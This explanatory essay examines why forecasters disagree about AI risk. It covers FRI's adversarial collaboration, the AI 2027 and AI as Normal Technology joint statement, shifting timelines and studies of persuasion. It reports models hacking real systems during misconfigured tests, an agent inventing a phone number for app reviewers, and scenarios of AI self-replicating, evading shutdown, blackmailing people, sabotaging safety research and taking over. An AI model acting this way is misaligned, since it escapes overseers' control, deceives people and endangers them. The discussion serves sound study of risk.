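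Otherwise, the skeptics wanted to see practical demonstrations of danger, such as an AI system influencing an election on its own initiative or a company shutting down an expensive system because it had sought power. They also wanted to know whether superforecasters would come to expect a technology capable of killing everyone. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in making AI safe. Spending a month on either group's questions would have done little to persuade the other group.

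Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, if AI became a partisan issue, or if AI systems wrote published review articles and bestselling apps. The groups disagreed greatly about whether the government would require testing, but learning the answer would not have changed either group's median estimate.

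One of the quick questions, whether AI would solve at least one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, seems to have been answered already. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. The skeptics had given this a higher chance (20%) than the concerned group had (10%). But the result has little bearing on the dispute, because the median concerned participant had said their risk estimate would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the skeptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

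Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events before 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement, at least among the events they asked about. But they asked about each event separately, and someone whose view would barely change after any one of five alarming events might still change it a lot if all five happened. The events are also likely to occur together, since an AI system that can evade shutdown can probably do other things on the list.

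### The crux both sides shared

The best shared crux was the first one in the table, which was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, counting both the quick and the careful version. The next best question came top for only seven pairs.

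Even so, it wasn't expected to achieve much. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected fall in the gap at about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. (Averaging the pair's gaps directly gives about 21.7.) The two people were Blake, the skeptic who wrote in character, and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
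| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake's estimate would hardly change either way. The two would probably end up closer, because both think evaluators probably won't find these abilities, and that result would make Yael less worried. Both would move in the same direction, Yael much further, rather than meeting somewhere in between, as people often imagine opponents doing when a crux is resolved.

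Some skeptics would have reacted more strongly than Blake to a positive finding. Gus would have gone from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim from 0.02% to 5%. Kim feared that a single mistake or "a single grumpy human" could release an AI virus that nobody could hunt down. James was unimpressed, and pointed out that a model might just barely have all three abilities, might never use them, and might have no reason to hurt anyone. He also expected people to improve their safeguards in response to the discovery.

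The concerned group disagreed about whether it would be bad news if evaluators found the abilities they were testing for. Xander would have raised the estimated risk by ten percentage points, because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Zoe would have been a little less worried, since good evaluators would have caught the problem in time. Ume gave the most extreme answer, a drop from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that no sensible person would test these abilities in the open, and that a system which displayed them without doing harm was probably safe. The same finding would have made Kim far more worried.

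### Where that crux stands in late 2026

The question remains open until the end of 2030 unless evaluators reach a positive conclusion first. Evidence on parts of it appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and saw no attempt at concealment in the four cases it described. Ume had doubted that anyone would choose to test dangerous abilities in the open, but in these cases it happened by accident.

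A model that can acquire resources, for example by breaking into a computer, may not be able to copy itself onto that computer or keep running while people try to remove it. A positive answer requires evaluators to conclude that models can do all three in realistic conditions. Two concerned participants, Zoe and Stella, thought that avoiding deactivation would be the hardest. Zoe pointed out that copies running on computers rented from a cloud company would leave logs for investigators to follow.

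It is also unclear how difficult "avoiding deactivation" has to be. A model that pays several cloud companies to run spare copies might qualify, or it might have to hide inside a well-guarded private data centre. Blake noticed another weakness, that the question is about what evaluators can get a model to do. He would have given a much lower probability to a model doing all this unprompted.

Still, the median skeptic's 1% now looks too low for a question with four years left to run, and the concerned group's 25% looks more sensible. If the answer turns out to be yes, Blake and Yael will, by their own account, end up 30 points apart instead of 23, but the median skeptic would be ten times as worried. A yes could therefore make the skeptics take the risk much more seriously without bringing the two camps close to agreement.

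### Similar totals over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, so FRI asked for the chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The chance was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. FRI calculated these figures by subtracting each group's median for "none of these" from 100%.

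| When one of the bad outcomes first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. The table shows that the concerned group expected the danger to be mostly over by 2100, one way or the other, while the skeptics expected it to have barely begun. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time.

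Surprisingly, the two groups were partly worried about different things. One bad outcome on the list was a miserable world in which people deliberately use AI to oppress one another, for example through global surveillance. Skeptics gave this a 4% chance of happening before 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. They gave AI systems intentionally causing extinction a 0.02% chance, compared with the concerned group's 12%. A skeptic and a worried researcher could therefore agree on a 30% or 40% chance of a bad outcome over a thousand years and want to spend money on different precautions. Nobody has a record of accuracy on thousand-year forecasts.

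The groups agreed about how soon AI would become powerful. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But when FRI asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Some participants added that displacement needn't be bad.

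Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few percent of tasks may be the hardest, as developers of driverless cars discovered. Robots may improve much more slowly than software, and an AI system needs physical power to control the physical world. AI systems may also run short of useful data to learn from. People may also decide not to use powerful AI widely. Skeptics gave this a 20% chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

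The concerned group expected a much shorter delay. They argued that once AI could do research as well as people, it would speed up its own development, and that it wouldn't need robots because it could persuade, pay or blackmail people to act for it. The skeptics agreed with much of the first step of the four-step scenario, automated research, but doubted that it would quickly lead to AI controlling the world.

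One of the four careful questions was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every concerned forecast was higher than every skeptical one. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Of the 22, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

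Two concerned participants disagreed about whether rapid economic growth would indicate higher or lower risk from AI. Vincent put the risk at 60% with rapid growth and about 14% without it, reasoning that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would be powerful enough to end the world. Stella put it at 1% with rapid growth and about 20% without it. The growth question counted only production under human control, so Stella took rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI. Economists could therefore debate whether AI will cause explosive growth without resolving anything about safety.

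### Slow change and long arguments

Many of the disagreements came from different views of how the world works. Skeptics usually started from the observation that large changes take a long time. They recalled predicted disasters that had come to little, such as mass starvation from overpopulation or computer failures at the start of 2000. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Skeptics applied the standard to the claim that AI would kill everyone after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and worried researchers applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

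Teshi, a concerned participant, described the difference well. Skeptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five items, and someone gives each item a 50% chance on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The skeptic's list leads to a risk of

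$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%,$$

and the concerned participant's to a risk of

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%.$$

Both people are equally uncertain about every item, and their answers differ mostly because they treat different outcomes as the default. To make progress, they would have to argue about what would happen if nobody did anything special to prevent a catastrophe.

For many participants, the risk depended on what an advanced AI system would want. Gus thought it might be just as happy doing pure mathematics as killing people, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at only 15%. Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches, but nobody has tried to exterminate every one on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI system could endanger people without hating them, by using up the land and energy they depend on, much as people have destroyed animals' habitats. Stella added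 that somebody will eventually build a system with a goal that has no natural limit, and that a safe system built earlier will help only if it can stop the dangerous one.

Skeptics distrusted this kind of argument more than they found fault with this one in particular. Blake wrote that the world has too many moving parts for such theories to work out as planned, and several skeptics wanted to see the behaviour in a real system first. Readers on both sides may be frustrated, the concerned when they ask which premise is wrong and hear only that the distant future is hard to predict, and the skeptical when they ask exactly how AI would kill everyone and get a general argument about goals.

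Long theoretical arguments about new technology have often been wrong, which is a good reason to discount them, but hardly enough to justify a probability of one in a million. Waiting for a demonstration of the danger makes sense only if the first one is likely to be small enough to survive. FRI didn't test whether trusting such arguments or waiting for a demonstration makes people more accurate. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments do so on other subjects too, and whether they forecast better or worse as a result.

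The participants disagreed less about what to do than you would expect from their probability estimates. Gus called a 1% risk "a high risk". Blake thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

### How much can 22 people show?

The project had no control group. If FRI had asked another 22 people for estimates in April and again in May, without any reading or calls, it could have seen how much of the change came from the news. People chosen for extreme views also tend to give less extreme answers when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Either effect could account for a fall from 25% to 20%. If the news alone would have pushed the two camps apart, a control group might also have shown that the discussions did more than they seemed to.

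FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Views also varied widely within each group. By the end, the least worried member of the concerned group put the risk at 2.4% and the most worried skeptic put it at 2%, so their estimates were closer to each other than to those of most people in their own groups.

Open Philanthropy paid for the project, helped choose the concerned participants, recommended reading to the skeptics and supplied one of the visiting experts. Its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. There is no sign that it tried to influence the results, and the project did not convert the skeptics. But its staff may have recommended people who share their way of thinking about AI risk. Other worried experts might have argued differently, perhaps with more of the evidence from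 existing systems that the skeptics wanted.

The moderators weren't always neutral. In one thread that Rosenberg and colleagues reproduce, a moderator spent several posts arguing the concerned side's case to Blake, including the idea that an ambitious AI system would hurry to claim the resources of an expanding universe. The moderator openly said they were arguing a position to understand it better. Even so, an adversarial collaboration works best when someone who believes the case makes it, for the reasons that Nemeth's experiments on devil's advocates suggest.

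The rankings of cruxes are also uncertain. FRI tested how much the order depended on chance by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same eleven people in each group. The concerned group's top questions held up well. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in roughly three-quarters of the samples, but much of the order further down was due to chance.

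People also changed their answers when they had longer to think. On the question about a pair of escalating AI disasters, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's. So the disasters would have made them more worried according to their ten-minute answers, but less worried according to their one-hour answers. After the hour, one participant answered 90% and another 6%. Participants spent only ten minutes on most of the project's questions.

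Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Risk Analysis* that December, under the title *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle of the 2024 report mentioned the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the new one mentions only its "limits". The new subtitle fairly describes what happened to the participants' estimates, but it understates the value of the list of cruxes that the skeptics and the concerned group wrote together, which gives both camps predictions to check in 2030.

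## What did the authors of two rival AI scenarios agree on?

In July 2025, members of two teams that had written opposing accounts of AI's future spent two days looking for a prediction about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they couldn't find one.

### Two accounts of the future

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems chiefly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without these systems. China steals one of its models in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a system that codes better than any person, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because other parts of research hold it back. But the systems then learn those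 parts too, and each generation helps build a better one. About a year after automating its coding, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task.

Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings. If they race on, AI systems with goals of their own come to run nearly everything and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If they slow down, they have a few months to switch to a safer design, and it works. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team had tried to write a good ending that relied less on luck but had trouble making one realistic.

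Two weeks later, by coincidence, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the source of the slow-adoption argument. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Deployment takes time partly because institutions can be very slow to change. Air traffic controllers, for example, still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

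Narayanan and Kapoor don't think "normal" means dull or predictable. They point out that chatbots have already harmed some users' mental health in ways that surprised most observers. But they expect people to be able to control AI systems even without giving them the right goals, and don't think this looks particularly hard.

### Where do they part?

Both sides expect AI to take over parts of AI research, but they disagree about what would happen if AI took over all of it. *AI 2027* predicts rapid progress to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles that matter lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, it might need data that can only come from people using it in hospitals or offices, and improving its algorithm wouldn't make a hospital change its rules.

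The four-step scenario omits this question. It goes straight from automated research to the resulting system's goals, and assumes the system is powerful enough to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably have told its author to add a step.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, published a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. He treated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves, as a crux, and was surprised that they had barely mentioned it. They answered that they had said little about it because they didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. They felt that Alexander had mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer him point by point because they would probably talk past him too. But they accepted in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement,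 which makes it at least a partial crux for them as well.

They also misunderstood each other about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple software. Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, so Alexander was answering a claim they hadn't made and would have failed an ideological Turing test on this point. Their prediction has held so far, but only narrowly, since AI has probably matched superforecasters on FRI's test.

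Readers of both texts often look for a position in between, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is harder to find than it seems, because each side has a complete picture of how technology changes society and combining parts of both may produce contradictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly. The two sides disagree even about the present. People who believe AI is spreading very fast often cite the fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

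A consistent middle position seems possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor come close to describing one. They say their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore expect most businesses to adopt AI slowly and still fear a system used only inside the company that built it.

### From a workshop to a joint essay

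The July workshop took place at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Thomas Larsen took part from the *AI 2027* side and Kapoor from the other, along with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Carlini brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft of what the two sides agreed about, based on his conversations with both. Larsen, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor then rewrote it several times until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

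The authors listed eleven points of agreement, which are claims of quite different kinds:

| They agreed that | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists | Partly definition, partly forecast |
| Strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology | Definition |
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Forecast of what is possible |
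| AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then | Forecast |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Forecast |
| Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act on people's values | Present fact |
| AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Policy |
| Companies should be open about safety and accept independent audits | Policy |
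| Governments should build up expertise on AI | Policy |
| It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | Value judgment |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Policy |

They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Today, someone whose task a machine takes over can usually move to another task. With strong AGI, the machine would be better at the new task too, so the second agreement follows almost entirely from the definition. Still, it led Narayanan and Kapoor to make the useful concession that if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

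In their first point of agreement, the authors expect that until strong AGI arrives, automating one part of AI research will leave another as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up "but not dramatically so".

Some of the other forecasts could hardly be proved wrong. The authors wrote that it is *possible* that AI will master the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Even if every AI system books flights perfectly by then, the authors can still say that failure had been possible.

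The policy agreements may be the most useful, because a legislator can act on them without deciding whose forecast is right. But they obscure a large disagreement about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will provide much of the safety. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail once AI far exceeds human ability, and so treats solving alignment first as extremely important.

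The firmest forecast they all shared was that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI systems unable to "independently discover new science".

Even here, people with very different beliefs could sign the same sentence because it said "probably". Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, and AXRP's interview with Lifland suggests that Kokotajlo still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it "anytime soon", so they presumably gave this a far lower chance. If they had said 1%, the two sides would have been about as far apart as the camps in the 2023 collaboration were about catastrophe. Workshop participants had looked for strongly held disagreements, and may have missed this one because none of them was sure that strong AGI was coming soon.

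The agreement also depended on when they wrote it. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, so he could hardly have signed a statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

### Have AI agents already discovered new science?

The Millennium Prize Problem that OpenAI's agents solved in September 2026 concerned the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof. The two sides had not expected AI to discover new science independently even by early 2029, but their joint essay defined neither "independently" nor "new science", so it is debatable whether this result counts.

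Few people who read the forecast in 2025 would have guessed that it left room for AI to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics within a year. Defending the forecast on the grounds that mathematics isn't a science, because a mathematician needs no laboratory, would therefore be weak.

The agents could still have made a discovery even though people posed the problem, just as a student does when she solves a problem that her supervisor suggested. The method raises a better objection, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents discovered the proof but were less independent than they appeared.

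The best evidence for the forecast comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days for each paper, $3,000 in AI model credit, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

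The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and spent less than half of their credit. When other AI systems criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something new.

The reviewers may have been biased, because they had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. But in dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either. Narayanan was on the research team, and the result favors his side of the dispute. The team has released most of its material so others can judge. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

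The two results are easier to reconcile given that an agent can tell whether its proof is correct by having a computer check every step, while no program can decide whether an experiment was worth doing. The shared forecast therefore already looks wrong about mathematics, more than two years before the date it was about. It may still be right about research whose answers can't be checked automatically.

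The other forecasts have held up better. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had mastered many prominent benchmarks in the previous two years. They also had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it lost track of where it had stored the correct login details and invented a phone number to give to Apple's reviewers. A person had to step in over one of these mistakes. This is much like the unreliability that the joint essay forecast for 2029.

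### How opponents can share an error

A statement signed by two opponents has some credibility because each had a reason to catch the other's mistakes, but people look mainly for mistakes that favour the other side. During 2025, the *AI 2027* authors were moving their forecasts later, partly because events had gone more slowly than they expected and partly because critics had found faults in their model. If they moved too far, the error brought them closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had no reason to object.

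Both sides had also watched the same AI systems in 2025 and seen the same failures. Experts and superforecasters made a similar mistake in the 2022 tournament, when both underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Writing a text together probably makes such underestimates more likely, because each side removes the claims it can't accept, and bold predictions are likely to be among the first cut.

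An arbiter might have helped. Carlini organised the project but was also an author, and nobody had the job of asking what "independently" meant. The standard procedure also requires designing a test and writing down what each possible result would show, but the group did neither. One reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and an answer would have made the essay more useful.

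It did improve on the earlier exchange of posts by requiring each side to approve the description of its own view, so neither could refute a claim that the other had never made. It was also much quicker than a full adversarial collaboration, taking about four months from workshop to publication.

### What became of the promised measures?

At the end of the Asterisk essay, the authors wrote that they were working together on ways to tell early which of the two futures was coming. No joint set of measures seems to have appeared by December 2026, but each side has developed its own.

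Narayanan and Kapoor helped start CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which ran both the app experiment and the study of the two research papers. CRUX gives agents a few long, messy real-world tasks and examines in detail how the agents carry them out. Kapoor and colleagues describe a team of 17 people with a range of expectations about AI, but the team doesn't include Carlini or any of the *AI 2027* authors.

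Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026 that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. They later revised this to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project, where they work, put it at 70–90%. It also admitted that some predictions were wrong, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had apparently not happened.

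Neither project measures how fast hospitals, courts and businesses change what they do, yet Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on that speed. They have said that an agent's abilities are necessary but not always sufficient for large effects on society. If CRUX's agents pass every test next year, the *AI 2027* authors will feel vindicated, but Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the slow process of adoption has only begun.

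### How have their expectations moved?

The *AI 2027* authors first moved their forecasts later and then much earlier. They have changed which milestone they emphasise, so the entries in this table aren't all comparable:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median dates for strong AGI: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | The same medians: 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
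| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a "superhuman AI researcher" a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the latest update expect that researcher in 2027, and they give AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April 2026 entry comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the last two entries come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

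The main reason for the November change was a report by METR, which had studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the company five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of this below 4%.

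A surprise that large is a good reason to distrust the old model, but the new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR considered most useful, shortly before first selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the authors were right to move their dates earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that people who had listened to the companies should have changed their minds months earlier.

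The report also bears on the joint essay's forecast that research would speed up, but not dramatically, before strong AGI. The authors had not agreed on a number for "dramatically", so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that a doubling doesn't qualify, even if others could reasonably say it does.

Narayanan has changed his view much less. In September 2026, before METR's report, he commented on a chart showing how much of its research Anthropic had automated. He noted that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, with AI doing any task that someone can specify and people doing the work in between, which is hard to describe but still essential. He didn't rely on the weaknesses that CRUX had found in AI agents, because he thought AI might overcome them soon.

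This makes it hard to test his view by improving the agents. But he now disagrees strongly with *AI 2027* about the near term, which is the kind of disagreement the CSET workshop couldn't find. *AI 2027* predicts that a company could do without its human researchers by the end of 2027, while he expects people to remain the bottleneck.

The two sides have also moved closer on policy. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on AI research done without people, because that is where people could lose control. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, or at least slow down a great deal, before they reach that point.

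## What has changed people's minds about AI risk?

*AI 2027* moved its dates earlier because of METR's report, while Narayanan, who had watched much of the same progress, kept his view. Arguments, events and the opinions of trusted people can all change a mind, and it is often hard to tell which one did. Someone who sees an AI system prove a theorem still needs an argument to draw any conclusion about danger from it. Many of the best-known changes of mind concern how soon powerful AI will arrive, and people can move that date by twenty years without becoming any more afraid of it.

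### The 2021 conversations

In September 2021, Yudkowsky argued for several days in a text chat with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Later that year he did the same with Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcripts. The conditions for persuasion were very good, since everyone knew the subject, had plenty of time, and already took the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

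Ngo hoped people could build AI systems that think up plans, for example in scientific research, without pursuing goals of their own. Yudkowsky answered that most of the danger lies in the search for plans that work, whoever carries them out. Neither gave up his main position.

Some smaller concessions came afterwards, when Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work, sent Yudkowsky his comments. Tallinn thought the main crux was whether there is a threshold beyond which an AI system is bound to improve itself until it is catastrophically powerful. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that a system well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could reach superintelligence, but much less sure how far below that level the threshold lay. He also admitted that AI had advanced faster in the 2010s than he had argued in an older debate with the economist Robin Hanson.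 Tallinn said he had overlooked an obvious reason for an AI system to kill people, which is that they might build a rival to it. Both men changed their minds on these points, though Tallinn was already worried about AI risk.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about speed. Christiano expected increasingly useful AI to transform the economy before anything overwhelming arrived, while Yudkowsky expected a more sudden jump. They struggled to find a near-term prediction that divided them, and eventually settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI did reach gold that year, so the odds shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of at least

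$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2.$$

He deserves credit for that, but it is weak evidence about sudden jumps.

Paul Christiano now expects powerful AI very soon. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a chance of about one in three that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. If so, ten years of events and arguments have mostly changed when he expects the danger, not how he describes it.

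### Audiences before and after

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and afterwards 64% did. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules reward the side that gains votes. We can't tell from the net change of three points how many people changed their minds. Perhaps 3% of the audience switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side, or perhaps 20% did and 17% switched the other way.

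Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, avoided this problem by matching each person's two answers. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In surveys before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

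| How much they had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

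Newcomers moved much more than experts. Kestin and Soares asked how much people had read, and newcomers started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so they were not necessarily uncommitted. The median starting estimate was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The same talk might have affected those researchers very differently.

Experts who didn't change their minds may have already taken the arguments into account, in which case hearing them again should have made no difference. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to the counterarguments, such as Kestin's point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI. But only two experts changed their minds, so there is very little change to explain.

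The study had no comparison group, and Soares was the speaker and a co-author. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The ranges were also so wide that a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a shorter attempt to persuade a more skeptical group. In the study, 111 AI experts rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

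Even a large shift in a survey may not lead anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to take part in governing AI, and they acknowledge in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation.

### Hinton, Bengio and Patel

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Large language models had also convinced him that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies can each learn something different and share it immediately.

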